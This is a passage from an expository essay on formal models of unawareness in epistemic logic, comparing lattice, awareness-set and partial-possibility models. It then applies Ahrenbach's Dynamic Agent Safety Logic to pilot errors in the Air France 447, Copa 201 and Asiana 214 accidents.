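| The second line is open | w1, w3 | w2, w4 | v1, v2 |
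| The tank is empty or the second line is open | w1, w2, w3 | w4 | v1, v2 |
| The tank is empty or it is not | all six states | none | none |
| The second line is open or it is not | w1, w2, w3, w4 | none | v1, v2 |

The last two facts are both trivial. In an ordinary state space they would be the same event, but here they are different events with different base spaces.

Heifetz and colleagues write Π(ω) for the set of states that the agent considers possible at ω, which may come from a poorer space than ω does. Suppose the unaware agent has a working gauge on the tank. At w1, w2 and v1 it considers only v1 possible, and at w3, w4 and v2 it considers only v2 possible. As in the ordinary model, the agent knows an event at ω when Π(ω) lies inside that event. It is aware of an event at ω when Π(ω) lies in a space that can express the event.

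At w1 the agent therefore knows that the tank is empty. It is unaware of both the event that the second line is open and the event that it is closed, because v1 belongs to neither. It also does not know the disjunction "the tank is empty or the second line is open". Awareness sets were first needed to rule out this unwanted belief. Monotonicity still holds, because one event implies another only if every state in the first is also in the second, and v1 is in the event that the tank is empty but not in the disjunction. The safety precondition for opening the hatch involves the second line, so it has its base in the rich space. The agent cannot ask whether this precondition holds and can check only the part about the tank.

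This model satisfies all three axioms, as well as necessitation and monotonicity, yet the agent is unaware of the second line at w1, w2, w3 and w4. The proof of the theorem fails at step 3. As KU introspection requires, the agent knows at no state that it is unaware of the line. But "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the line" mentions the line, so it holds at the four rich states and is undefined at v1 and v2. Necessitation therefore does not apply to it, because necessitation concerns only the set of all states. The agent knows the set of all six states but not the set of four. The model gives up only real states. Knowledge and awareness still depend only on the event, as event sufficiency requires, although an event now includes its base space.

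The distinction between trivial events also explains some otherwise puzzling behaviour. Walker imagines that Donald, who has never thought of a bank run, has decided to buy HSBC shares. Someone tells him, "There will or will not be a bank run on HSBC." In a standard Bayesian model, this message rules out no state and so could not change his mind. In the lattice model, it expresses an event that Donald did not know because he could not conceive of it, and he might reasonably reconsider.

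### Conditions on the possibility sets

The sets Π(ω) cannot be arbitrary. Heifetz and colleagues impose these conditions:

- Confinement. The states that the agent considers possible all lie in one space, which is no richer than the space of the state it is in.
- Generalized reflexivity. They include the state it is in, or that state's projection.
- Stationarity. At each state that the agent considers possible, it would consider the same states possible.
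- Projections preserve ignorance. Moving from a state to its projection does not give the agent any knowledge or awareness that it lacked.
- Projections preserve knowledge. After such a move the agent still knows everything it knew before that the poorer vocabulary can express.

Stationarity gives the agent introspection. Generalized reflexivity makes everything the agent knows true, so the agent cannot hold a false belief in this form of the model. The conditions on projections matter most when one agent reasons about another.

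Suppose that an engineer at w1 knows that the tank is empty and is aware of the second line, but cannot tell whether the line is open. She considers w1 and w2 possible. At both states, the operator considers only v1 possible, so she knows that he is unaware of the line. At v1, the only state he considers possible, she also considers only v1 possible. He therefore believes she knows that the tank is empty, but he cannot consider what she knows about the line.

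Modica and Rustichini's earlier model, published in 1999, could not represent this. It had poorer spaces for an agent's subjective view, but it was built for one agent. According to Schipper, if a modeller simply adds a second agent, that agent's possibilities must lie in the same space as the first agent's, so the engineer would have to think that the operator was aware of everything the engineer was. Heifetz and colleagues avoid this by allowing an agent's possibility set at any state to lie in a still poorer space.

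### Events and sentences compared

The lattice model and the awareness logic can express the same things about explicit knowledge. Schipper attributes this result to Halpern and Leandro Rêgo. It applies to awareness structures that meet the two restrictions from the last section (a vocabulary generates awareness, and agents know what they are aware of) and whose arrows divide the worlds into groups, where the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same group. To convert such a structure into a lattice, the modeller copies every world once for each possible vocabulary. Every sentence about explicit knowledge keeps its truth value at each copy whose vocabulary can express it. Lattices can also be converted into awareness structures.

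The equivalence does not extend to arbitrary awareness sets. The lattice cannot represent a person who is aware of φ ∧ ψ but not of ψ ∧ φ, because both sentences correspond to the same event. This limitation does not matter for modelling missing concepts, but it does for modelling other failures of reasoning.

In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo trace the remaining differences mainly to the lattice model's three-valued logic and its notion of validity. In that model, a sentence may be true, false or undefined, and it is valid if it is true wherever it is defined. "The second line is open or it is not" is valid even though it is undefined at v1.

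A more practical difference is that the lattice, unlike an awareness structure, contains the agent's own model as a separate part. A modeller could therefore show the operator the poor space without telling him anything new. This is convenient in game theory, where players reason about one another. In 2009 Jing Li got a similar result with product models, which start from questions. A full state specifies a yes or no answer to every question, while the agent's own states specify answers only to the questions it can ask. Li keeps awareness separate from the arrows, as Fagin and Halpern do, but still gives the agent a poorer space.

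The lattice model has a corresponding weakness, since it does not record what an agent's evidence implies about things the agent cannot conceive of. In *Awareness Logic*, Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2021) object that its single map Π combines uncertainty and unawareness. They start from an ordinary model with arrows and, for every subset of the atomic propositions, make a copy restricted to that subset, with the same arrows. A separate awareness map sends each world to its copy in the agent's vocabulary. They call the result a Kripke lattice, because logicians call models with arrows Kripke models. Following the awareness map from ω and then the arrows gives Π(ω).

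A Kripke lattice can distinguish two operators who have never conceived of the second line but have different information about it. One has a temperature gauge that reads differently when the line is open, and the other has no such gauge. Both explicitly know only that the tank is empty, and in the two-space model both consider only v1 possible. In a Kripke lattice, w1 and w2 keep separate copies even in the poorer vocabulary, and an arrow joins them only for the operator without the gauge. The operator with the gauge already has information that would settle whether the line is open if someone explained what a feed line was.

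Whether a model should include such information is the same dispute as the one about implicit knowledge. A reviewer of Belardinelli and Rendsvig's paper defended the single map, arguing that Heifetz and colleagues take explicit knowledge as basic and derive awareness from it. Belardinelli and Rendsvig do not choose between the two views. They prove that Kripke lattices agree with both older models on explicit knowledge when the arrows divide the worlds into groups, and with awareness structures on implicit knowledge too. They leave open how the model of Heifetz and colleagues compares on implicit knowledge, which Belardinelli and Schipper addressed in 2023.

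## Being aware of something and wrong about it

The plausibility axiom is a one-way implication: if an agent is unaware of an event, it does not know the event and does not know that it does not know it. In 1994 Modica and Rustichini had gone further and defined unawareness as this double lack of knowledge, U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent is then aware of E exactly when it knows E or knows that it does not know E. The lattice model of Heifetz and colleagues and Li's model both use this definition. Holliday rejects it because an agent can have E in mind, be wrong about it, and still count as unaware of it.

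The definition is attractive because it needs no operator beyond K. According to *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Modica and Rustichini started from an infinite regress in which the unaware agent does not know E, does not know that it does not know E, and so on. They showed that, under suitable assumptions, the first two levels imply all the others.

### The overconfident investor

Holliday's counterexample is the investor from the first section, who believes he knows that a firm is profitable. The firm is actually losing money and committing fraud to hide it. Let E be the event that the firm is profitable.

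1. E is false and nobody can know a falsehood, so the investor does not know E.
2. He believes that he knows E.
3. An agent that believes something does not know its negation. So the investor does not know that he does not know E.
4. By steps 1 and 3 and the definition, he is unaware of E.
5. But he is plainly aware of E. He has thought about whether the firm is profitable, reached a conclusion and may be about to put money on it.

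The mistaken agent at the hatch is in the same position, so the definition makes it unaware of what its gauge wrongly indicates. Suppose the unaware agent's K-arrows, like its B-arrows, lead from each of w1 and w2 to both worlds. Then at both worlds it does not know that the second line is open, and it knows that it does not know. The definition therefore makes it aware of a feed line it has never conceived of. In the ordinary four-world model, then, the definition misclassifies both agents.

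Holliday gets a stronger result by also assuming that anyone who believes E believes that he knows E. Everyone with a false belief is then in the investor's position, and no agent can be aware of E and falsely believe it. If belief also requires awareness, as Fagin and Halpern hold for explicit belief, nobody can have a false belief.

This is nearly the same collapse as in the first section, where negative introspection turned all of an agent's beliefs into knowledge. Modica and Rustichini do not assume negative introspection for every event. But if "aware of E" means "knows E or knows that it does not know E", then an agent that is aware of E but does not know E must know that it does not know E. Negative introspection therefore holds, by definition, for everything the agent is aware of.

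### Which premise could a defender give up?

Step 1 holds in this dispute because Modica and Rustichini, Heifetz and colleagues, and Li all require knowledge to be true. Step 3 follows if agents believe what they know and never hold contradictory beliefs. These models are meant to describe agents whose only shortcoming is that they cannot conceive of everything, so they exclude contradictory beliefs, though real people sometimes hold them.

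The argument only requires that an investor like the one in Step 2 be possible, and he doesn't have to be certain of what he believes. Holliday notes that "believes" can mean "assigns a probability of at least p", for any p at which this belief is incompatible with knowing the opposite. In Robert Aumann's standard framework for knowledge and probability, any p above zero meets this condition. An investor who doesn't know that the firm is profitable, but assigns even a ten per cent probability to knowing it, therefore counts as unaware of its profitability.

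The extra assumption behind the stronger result is easier to dispute. It fits belief in the sense of subjective certainty, which Holliday finds in the work of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, but not the weaker sense in which someone says "I believe the firm is profitable, but I haven't seen the audited accounts". This more cautious investor may well know that he does not know, in which case he is aware under the definition, as he should be. So the stronger result rules out only false beliefs held with certainty.

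That leaves step 5. A defender could say that "unaware" is a technical term and need not match ordinary usage. But economists who use the definition describe unawareness as a lack of conception, and the investor has and uses the concept of profit. His behaviour shows this too, since he would presumably pay more for a contract that pays a bonus if the firm makes a profit than for one without the bonus.

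### The defence from partitions

A better defence is that Modica and Rustichini designed the definition for agents whose knowledge is partitional, meaning that the K-arrows divide the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Halpern proved in 2001 that the definition is correct for these agents in awareness structures where an agent's vocabulary determines what it is aware of, if "know" means explicit knowledge. *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* extends his result to several agents.

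To prove this, suppose an agent is aware of φ but does not explicitly know it. Then φ is false at some world in the agent's group. Since the agent considers the same group possible from every world in it, it does not know φ at any of them. It also has the vocabulary for "I do not know φ", which uses only the atomic propositions in φ, so it explicitly knows that it does not know φ. Conversely, explicitly knowing either φ or "I do not know φ" requires the vocabulary of φ, and therefore awareness of φ.

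The investor cannot exist in such a structure. If he did not know that the firm is profitable, he would know that he did not know it, and so could not believe that he did. He is not a counterexample to Halpern's lemma, which fails in general once knowledge is not partitional. But his case shows that the two conditions in the lemma coincide only in a restricted class of models, so their equivalence there is not enough to define awareness if the modeller wants to describe mistakes.

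The defence has a further limit. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) points out that partitional knowledge in an ordinary state space makes the agent aware of everything under this definition. Negative introspection guarantees that an agent who does not know E knows that it does not. A modeller who keeps the ordinary space can therefore get unawareness from the definition only where negative introspection fails. But negative introspection also fails wherever an agent wrongly believes that it knows something, and the definition cannot distinguish the two cases. Awareness sets and lattices avoid this problem by adding vocabulary to the model, but the distinction then comes from that vocabulary rather than from the definition.

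The definition could use belief instead, so that an agent is unaware of E when it does not believe E and does not believe that it does not believe E. This correctly counts the investor as aware of E, because he believes it. Holliday still finds the definition unsatisfactory for events, and one difficulty comes from axiom 5, one of the usual axioms for belief. Under that axiom, an agent that does not believe E believes that it does not believe E, so no agent would ever be unaware of anything.

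### Awareness without knowledge

Fagin and Halpern can model the investor because they don't define awareness in terms of knowledge. A modeller can put "the firm is profitable" in the investor's awareness set and leave out "the firm is committing fraud". Holliday allows the same freedom in a model of events by using possibilities that leave some questions open.

One possibility refines another if it settles everything the other settles and perhaps more. (Each possibility counts as a refinement of itself.) Seven possibilities are enough for the investor:

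| Possibility | Is the firm profitable? | Is it committing fraud? | Refined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | open | open | all seven |
| a | yes | open | a, a1, a2 |
| b | no | open | b, b1, b2 |
| a1 | yes | yes | a1 |
| a2 | yes | no | a2 |
| b1 (actual) | no | yes | b1 |
| b2 | no | no | b2 |

An event is a set of possibilities that contains every refinement of its members. Every possibility outside the event must also have some refinement that itself has no refinements in the event. The negation ¬E of an event E is the set of possibilities that have no refinement in E.

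Profit is therefore {a, a1, a2} and its negation is {b, b1, b2}, while o belongs to neither. Fraud is {a1, b1} and its negation is {a2, b2}. A possibility belongs to "E or F" if each of its refinements can be refined further into E or into F. So "there is fraud or there is not" contains all seven possibilities, including o, a and b, which do not settle whether there is fraud. Under these definitions, events obey the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not" (Boolean algebra), some of which fail in the lattice model.

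Holliday specifies which possibilities the agent is aware of with an awareness correspondence, a function that assigns a set of possibilities to each possibility, much as arrows do for knowledge. Suppose the investor is always aware of only o, a and b. He is aware of an event E if he can apply the distinction between E and ¬E starting from any possibility he is aware of. More exactly, for each such possibility, he must be aware of its coarsest refinements in E and those in ¬E, where the coarsest refinements are the ones that add no more detail than necessary. This must hold at the possibility he is in and at all its refinements.

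Profit passes the test because, starting from o, the coarsest refinement in Profit is a, the coarsest in its negation is b, and the investor is aware of both. Profit is already settled at a and b. Fraud fails because the coarsest refinements of o in Fraud are a1 and b1, and he is aware of neither. The test doesn't depend on what he knows or believes, so he can be aware of Profit whether he is right or wrong about it.

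### Symmetry, tautology and agglomeration

Awareness in Holliday's model satisfies three axioms:

- Symmetry. An agent is aware of E if and only if it is aware of ¬E.
- Tautology. Every agent is aware of Ω, the event that contains every possibility.
- Agglomeration. An agent that is aware of E and aware of F is aware of "E and F".

Holliday defends the tautology axiom by distinguishing awareness of an event from awareness of a sentence. On his account, an agent is aware of an event if it is aware of at least one sentence it understands that expresses the event. The investor has no concept of this kind of fraud, so "there is fraud or there is not" cannot make the investor aware of Ω, but "it is raining or it is not" also expresses Ω and can. Agglomeration assumes that agents can always combine their thoughts, which is an idealisation of the kind that troubled Schipper.

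The list omits the familiar principle that an agent aware of "E and F" is aware of F. The investor violates it. He is aware of Profit, which is the same event as "Profit and (Profit or Fraud)" because Profit implies "Profit or Fraud". But he is not aware of "Profit or Fraud", since from o the coarsest refinements in that event are a and b1. Holliday's own example is someone who can think about whether two players will reach a Nash equilibrium but has no concept of a correlated equilibrium, although every Nash equilibrium is one.

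In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) prove that a model of ordinary events that keeps symmetry must give up this principle.

1. E is the same event as "E and Ω", so by the principle the agent is aware of Ω.
2. By symmetry it is aware of the negation of Ω, which is the empty event ∅.
3. For any event F, ∅ is the same event as "∅ and F". So the agent is aware of F.

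An agent that is aware of anything is then aware of everything. Unlike the theorem of Dekel and colleagues, this result needs the axioms to hold only at the state in question. Fritz and Lederman think the principle is plausible for sentences but not for events. A person with no concept of a black hole can still consider the contradiction "there is a sheep and there is no sheep". In these models, that is the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole".

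Walker's Donald might reconsider buying bank shares on hearing that there will or will not be a bank run. Holliday's model of events alone cannot explain why, because in it the message expresses only Ω, which Donald already knew. The explanation has to come from the sentences Donald has become able to understand. Holliday sketches how to add awareness of sentences but leaves it for later work.

### Weakening plausibility

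The investor is a counterexample to only half of the Modica–Rustichini definition, the claim that an agent is unaware of something if he doesn't know it and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. The example is consistent with the other half, the plausibility axiom. But the impossibility theorem depends on that axiom, so a model of events that keeps the theorem's other premises has to change the axiom.

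Under Holliday's replacement, Nontrivial Plausibility, an agent unaware of E still does not know E. It also does not know that it does not know E, except when "the agent does not know E" is true at every possibility. In that case, "the agent does not know E" is the event Ω, which the agent knows by knowing any trivial truth it understands, even if it has never thought about E.

This exception blocks the step in the theorem's proof that applies plausibility to U(E). The agent knows U(E) in no state, so "the agent does not know U(E)" is Ω. Holliday shows that unawareness is possible once the exception is allowed. He has a reason for the exception beyond blocking the proof, because it follows from the distinction between events and sentences, which he needs anyway to make sense of the tautology axiom.

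The seven-possibility model is too small to satisfy KU introspection. The investor is unaware of fraud at every possibility in it, so the event "the investor is unaware of fraud" is the whole set Ω, and he therefore knows that he is unaware of fraud. A fuller model would include possibilities in which he has heard of the scheme.

Fritz and Lederman instead keep ordinary, complete worlds. At each world they divide the set of all worlds into cells, and an agent is aware of an event if every cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside it. The investor has two cells, one with the worlds where the firm is profitable and one with the rest. Both contain some worlds with fraud and some without, so the investor is unaware of fraud. This model also satisfies symmetry, tautology and agglomeration.

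They avoid the theorem by requiring the axioms of Dekel and colleagues only at "real" states, the ones a model is meant to describe. The other states only represent what an agent cannot rule out. For example, a modeller who wants predictions only for the case where a coin lands heads still needs a tails state to represent an agent who has not seen the coin. The axioms themselves suggest that these other states will violate them. The first two steps of the impossibility proof show that an agent unaware of E does not know that it does not know U(E). To represent this, the model needs a state where the agent does know U(E), and that state violates KU introspection.

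Fritz and Lederman construct a four-state example in which the agent is unaware of something at every state, and all three axioms hold at the real state. There, she knows that she is unaware of something, but there is no particular event that she knows she is unaware of. Martha, the card player who suspects there is a rule she has never heard of, is in the same position.

Holliday's model is more general than Fritz and Lederman's. With infinitely many possibilities, Holliday's agent might be able to divide any range of temperatures into narrower ranges without having the concept of an exact temperature. Fritz and Lederman's agent cannot, because its cells are the finest distinctions it can draw. Holliday also proves a representation theorem, by which some model of partial possibilities reproduces any Boolean algebra of events and its operators, provided that the awareness operator satisfies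 the three axioms and the knowledge and belief operators satisfy some minimal ones. Partial possibilities therefore add no assumptions about awareness beyond the three axioms. The theorem does not settle whether real agents satisfy agglomeration.

### A false belief that depends on a missing concept

The modeller represents the investor's mistake by adding arrows for belief. An agent believes an event it is aware of if every possibility its arrows reach belongs to that event. At b1, the actual possibility, the investor's arrows reach only a and its refinements, so he falsely believes that the firm is profitable. He has no belief about fraud because he is unaware of it, and his arrows would not settle the question anyway, since a does not specify whether there is fraud. If the firm were losing money honestly (b2), which is the only way he can imagine it losing money, his research would have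 found the losses in its accounts, and his arrows would lead to b and its refinements instead.

A second investor reads the same accounts but has heard of this kind of fraud. She is aware of all seven possibilities, and at b1 her arrows reach b1 as well as a and its refinements. She does not believe the firm is profitable, because she can see that the accounts do not rule out a fraud that would have produced them. Holliday predicts that the first investor will also lose this belief if someone tells him about the scheme.

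The comparison represents the investor's false belief as depending on his unawareness, but it does not derive that dependence. The modeller specifies the belief arrows and the awareness correspondence separately, and could have included an investor who is aware of the scheme but still believes in the profits, perhaps because he trusts the auditor. The claim that unawareness caused the mistake therefore rests on a judgement about what the first investor would have believed had he been aware of the scheme.

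The Modica–Rustichini condition cannot support that judgement because it classes the first investor as unaware of profitability, which would mean he needs someone to explain what a profit is. He could use a warning that the firm may be losing money, but he might well answer it by pointing to the accounts he has already checked. An explanation of how the fraud works would show him why those accounts are not enough. The condition's double lack of knowledge is still useful for analysing accidents.

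## From false belief to unsafe action

A pilot who pulls an aircraft's nose up presumably believes that this is safe, and an observer can infer that belief from the input. Ahrenbach formalizes this inference in Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL), so that a flight computer could work out from a pilot's inputs what he has missed. DASL's main theorem is that an agent who does something unsafe does not know that the safety precondition holds, and does not know that he does not know it. Modica and Rustichini defined unawareness as this double lack of knowledge.

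DASL grew out of a static logic that Ahrenbach developed with Alwyn Goodloe to analyse accidents in which a single pilot made a particular kind of reasoning error. A master's thesis on this earlier logic, *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, combines logics of knowledge, belief and safety, and finds a feature common to the accidents. It suggests a general way to prevent them but does not fully explore it. DASL adds operators for actions, which makes it easier to reason from what a pilot does to what he believes.

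### Acting and acting safely

Besides K and B, DASL has two operators for each action a. [a]φ means that φ holds after the agent does a, and [a,S]φ means that φ holds after the agent does a safely. (The full notation also names the agent.) The derivation mostly uses the duals of these operators. ⟨a⟩φ is short for ¬[a]¬φ and means that the agent does a and φ then holds. Similarly, ⟨a,S⟩φ means that the agent does a safely and φ then holds.

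The function pre gives the condition under which an action is possible, and pre_s gives its safety precondition. At the hatch, pre(open) is the condition that the latch works, and pre_s(open) is p ∧ ¬q. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents in a simulated cockpit, separates the two conditions in a similar way. If a command breaks the interface rules, the simulator rejects it and the cockpit stays unchanged. If a command is valid but violates a safety constraint, the simulator carries it out and records the violation, which stays on the record even if the agent later recovers.

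In DASL, an action turns one model into another. The modeller lists the events that might be taking place and draws arrows between those an agent cannot tell apart. Each world in the new model pairs an old world with an event that could happen there, and an arrow joins two pairs if arrows join both their worlds and their events. In Ahrenbach's example, one person reads a piece of paper naming the winner of an Oscar while another watches. The reader considers one event possible and the watcher considers one for each nominee, so afterwards the reader knows who won and the watcher still does not.

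These definitions do not quite fit Ahrenbach's reading of ⟨a⟩φ, on which the agent actually carries out a. The accident analyses depend on that reading, but under the definitions ⟨a⟩true holds wherever a is possible, whether or not the agent chooses to do it. The latch works in all four worlds, so ⟨open⟩true holds in all of them, even for an agent that leaves the hatch shut. A simple repair is to make the agent's decision to act part of pre(a).

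### The rationality axiom

DASL uses the axioms from the first section: only T for knowledge, D, 4 and 5 for belief, and the three links between them, Kφ → Bφ, Bφ → BKφ and Bφ → KBφ. It adds two axioms about action. One, [a]φ → [a,S]φ, ensures that whatever must follow from an action also follows from doing it safely. The other is the rationality axiom:

⟨a⟩φ → B⟨a,S⟩φ

Ahrenbach explains the formula as the principle that a pilot can execute an action only if he believes he is executing a safe one. The formula is much stronger, because it applies to every φ, so the agent must also foresee everything that will be true after it acts.

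The mistaken agent is at w4 and considers only w2 possible. Suppose that opening the hatch does not change whether the tank is empty, so the tank is still not empty after the agent opens it. If φ is ¬p, the axiom implies that the agent believes it is opening the hatch safely and that the tank will not be empty afterwards. These beliefs cannot both be true, because opening the hatch safely requires an empty tank and opening it does not fill the tank. D rules out believing something impossible, so the full-strength axiom prevents the mistaken agent from opening the hatch at all, although DASL is supposed to describe this kind of accident.

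The published soundness proof does not expose the problem because its condition on models guarantees only that any result the agent expects from acting safely is an actual result of the action. The axiom requires the converse, that the actual result is one the agent expects. Fortunately, the theorem about unsafe action uses only the case where φ is "true", ⟨a⟩true → B⟨a,S⟩true, which expresses the principle Ahrenbach describes.

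### Deriving the double lack of knowledge

Let s stand for pre_s(a), the safety precondition of the action.

1. ¬s. The safety precondition is false.
2. ⟨a⟩true. The agent does a.
3. B⟨a,S⟩true. By the rationality axiom, the agent believes that it is doing a safely.
4. Bs. The agent can do a safely only where s holds, so it believes s.
5. ¬Ks. By line 1 and T, the agent does not know s.
6. BKs. By line 4, the agent believes that it knows s.
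7. ¬B¬Ks. By D, it does not also believe that it does not know s.
8. ¬K¬Ks. Since the agent believes whatever it knows, it does not know that it does not know s.

Lines 5 and 8 together make up the theorem. Line 5 depends only on s being false, and line 8 only on the agent having acted, so line 8 also applies to an agent that acts safely. For example, an operator may trust a gauge stuck at zero when the tank happens to be empty. If a belief that is right by luck is not knowledge, she has the same double lack of knowledge as the mistaken agent but comes to no harm.

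Ahrenbach interprets line 8 as a failure of negative introspection and describes such an agent as unaware that the safety precondition is unknown. But DASL's axioms imply that Bφ and ¬K¬Kφ are equivalent. Lines 4 to 8 show that an agent that believes φ does not know that it does not know φ. For the converse, suppose that the agent does not believe φ.

1. By axiom 5, it believes that it does not believe φ.
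2. It knows what it believes, so it knows that it has this belief.
3. By D and 4, an agent that believes it does not believe φ is right about that. So the agent knows that it does not believe φ.
4. If it knew φ, it would believe φ. So it also knows that it does not know φ.

The double lack of knowledge in DASL is therefore just belief in s without knowledge of s, and when s is false, so is the belief. Lines 1 and 4 already contain this false belief, and the remaining lines only restate it in the form of the Modica–Rustichini definition, which also applies to agents that have the concept in question, as Holliday's investor shows. Any agent without the belief knows that it does not know s, so the condition can never distinguish an agent that lacks a concept from one that is simply wrong.

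### Two safety properties

Ahrenbach proposes two properties that a cockpit should maintain:

- Safety Negative Introspection, ¬s → K¬Ks. If the safety precondition is false, the agent knows that it does not know it to be true.
- Unsafety Delivery, ¬s → K¬s. If the safety precondition is false, the agent knows that it is false.

Unsafety Delivery implies Safety Negative Introspection. T implies that an agent does not know any false proposition, and the agent knows this because it is a theorem of the logic. An agent that knows s is false therefore knows that it does not know s. Ahrenbach proves this with a longer argument that uses belief.

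The converse fails. Ahrenbach's counterexample has two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart, with s true in one and false in the other. The unsure agent at the hatch is in this situation. In w4 it cannot rule out w2, so it does not know that opening the hatch is unsafe, but it knows that it does not know whether opening it is safe.

Both properties fail whenever a pilot acts unsafely. Ahrenbach uses Unsafety Delivery to show how knowledge prevents accidents, since in DASL a pilot who knows that s is false does not do a. But the weaker property is enough, because a pilot who knows that he does not know s does not believe s either, and so, by the rationality axiom, does not do a. Making him doubt that the action is safe would therefore stop him, and that is easier than convincing him that it is dangerous.

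Ahrenbach wants to build the logic into a runtime safety monitor, and reported that a prototype was under construction. The monitor would compare the pilot's inputs with the state of the aircraft. If an input's safety precondition did not hold, the monitor would infer which instrument readings the pilot was unaware of. It would then temporarily dim or remove information that was not critical to safety, to avoid overloading him further. Once he corrected his inputs, the monitor would infer that he was aware of the critical readings and restore the display. The rationality axiom does not support this last inference, because a pilot may correct his inputs for some other reason and still hold the same false belief.

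Another proposal is to model several agents, so that when two pilots give conflicting inputs, the computer could infer that neither is aware of what the other is doing. This would suit aircraft such as the Airbus A330, whose two sidesticks are not mechanically connected. According to NASA's *What's Happening?*, a case study of the loss of Air France flight 447, the second pilot had no physical cue that his colleague was mostly commanding nose-up.

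### Three accidents in the logic

Pilots often misunderstand what their automation is doing. *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, a NASA paper, cites a 1995 issue of *Aviation Week* that lists 184 incidents and accidents involving mode awareness. Ahrenbach applies DASL to three accidents.

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law 2, in which they no longer prevent a stall. The pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled.

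Everyone on board Copa flight 201 died in June 1992 after the captain's attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether an aircraft is banking, gave faulty readings. According to Ahrenbach, the captain wrongly believed that the aircraft was banking left, rolled it 80 degrees to the right and put it into a steep dive. A working backup was available, and investigators believed he had tried to send its readings to his own display. Because of an outdated training module, he used a switch that sent his faulty readings to the co-pilot instead.

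Asiana flight 214 came in too low at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 and struck an embankment in front of the runway, killing three passengers and injuring 187 people. The captain had disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust, after which the autothrottle no longer controlled the aircraft's speed.

| Flight | Input in the formal analysis | Belief that DASL attributes to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
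| Air France 447 | hard nose-up | the aircraft is in Normal Law and all three airspeed indicators show cruising speed |
| Copa 201 | hard right roll | the backup attitude indicator also shows a left bank |
| Asiana 214 | large reduction in thrust | the autothrottle is on |

In each case, Ahrenbach specifies the actual configuration and the safety precondition, then applies the steps of the derivation. He carries out the Air France analysis in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He divides the instruments' continuous readings into ranges such as "cruise" and three grades of "slow". The recorder did not capture the right-hand airspeed display, and he assumes that the display continued to show the correct cruising speed. Coq verifies the theorem for this flight and for any action whose safety precondition is false.

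The verification shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms and Ahrenbach's description of the cockpit. It gives no reason to accept the rationality axiom or his choice of safety precondition. The axiom and the precondition determine which belief the logic attributes to the pilot, so checking them requires the accident reports.

### Finding or inference?

Ahrenbach claims that the only explanation for the nose-up commands on Air France 447 is that the pilot mistakenly believed the aircraft was in Normal Law. The summary of causes from the BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigation authority, lists "inappropriate control inputs" and the crew's failure to identify the stall, but no false belief about the flight mode.

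The body of the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) discusses the mode more tentatively. The second pilot called out the change to alternate law, 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected by NASA's account. The BEA considers it possible that the pilot flying "was not fully aware of this reconfiguration and of what it implied". He might then have accepted the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which the BEA offers as a possible explanation of his response to the stall warning that began about 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA also suggests, "among other hypotheses", that he made strong nose-up inputs because he had trouble adjusting to controls that now worked differently in pitch and roll. Ahrenbach's claim about the mode is therefore his own inference, although it is compatible with the BEA's analysis.

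The BEA gives other explanations for the pilot's actions. He may have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast, since he reduced thrust, said he had the impression that they "have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Training had led pilots to associate the vibrations of a stall with excessive speed. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's control inputs, may also have prompted him at one point to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up, a figure he may have remembered from the procedure for a stall warning at take-off.

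A more serious problem is the belief about airspeed. In Ahrenbach's formalisation, nose-up is safe only if the aircraft is in Normal Law and all three airspeed indicators show cruising speed. By the rationality axiom, the pilot must have believed all of this, including that the indicators agreed. But the BEA found that both co-pilots had recognised the loss of speed information. The pilot flying went on making nose-up inputs, and for those inputs the logic attributes a belief to him that the evidence contradicts. (The assumption about the right-hand indicator is doubtful too, since the BEA describes the speed on that side as invalid, but this does not affect the proof.)

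Ahrenbach could avoid the contradiction by removing the airspeeds from the safety precondition, leaving only the mode. The logic would then attribute to the pilot only the belief about Normal Law, but the only evidence for this choice would be the explanation the logic is supposed to test. A monitor built on this version would draw the pilot's attention to the mode, which might not correct his error if he feared flying too fast.

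The BEA supports the more general complaint that the cockpit made the situation hard to understand. It found that none of the messages on the central display helped the crew diagnose the airspeed problem, and that the altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning. Removing competing information, as Ahrenbach proposes, might have helped, though an alarm distracts in a different way than a crowded display does.

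The evidence of a false belief is much better for Asiana 214. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* that the pilot flying had a "faulty mental model" of the automation and inadvertently deactivated automatic control of airspeed. He told investigators he had thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*.

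Ahrenbach's formula describes the autothrottle as "off", but the NTSB describes a more complicated interaction in which overriding the autothrottle during a particular kind of descent puts the throttles into a mode called HOLD. Safety depends on the autothrottle controlling airspeed, and it can be switched on without doing so. The pilot misunderstood this interaction, and AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) quotes the NTSB's view that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately. So he may have believed that the autothrottle would protect him because he had never conceived of the circumstances in which it would not. His false belief would then depend on a missing concept, as the false belief of Holliday's investor does. DASL attributes the same belief to him whether he lacked the concept or had learned about HOLD and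 misremembered it.

### An agent with no concept of the second line

The unaware agent at the hatch has no such false belief about anything it has a word for. If it opens the hatch at w1, the rationality axiom implies B(p ∧ ¬q), and therefore B¬q. So DASL attributes to the agent a false belief that the second line is closed, although the agent has no concept of that line.

The axiom allows the agent to open the hatch only if its arrows lead only to w2, meaning that w2 is the only world it considers possible. In the original example, its arrows lead to both w1 and w2, so it does not believe the safety precondition. DASL therefore predicts that the agent will leave the hatch shut, although nothing it can conceive of gives it a reason to keep it shut.

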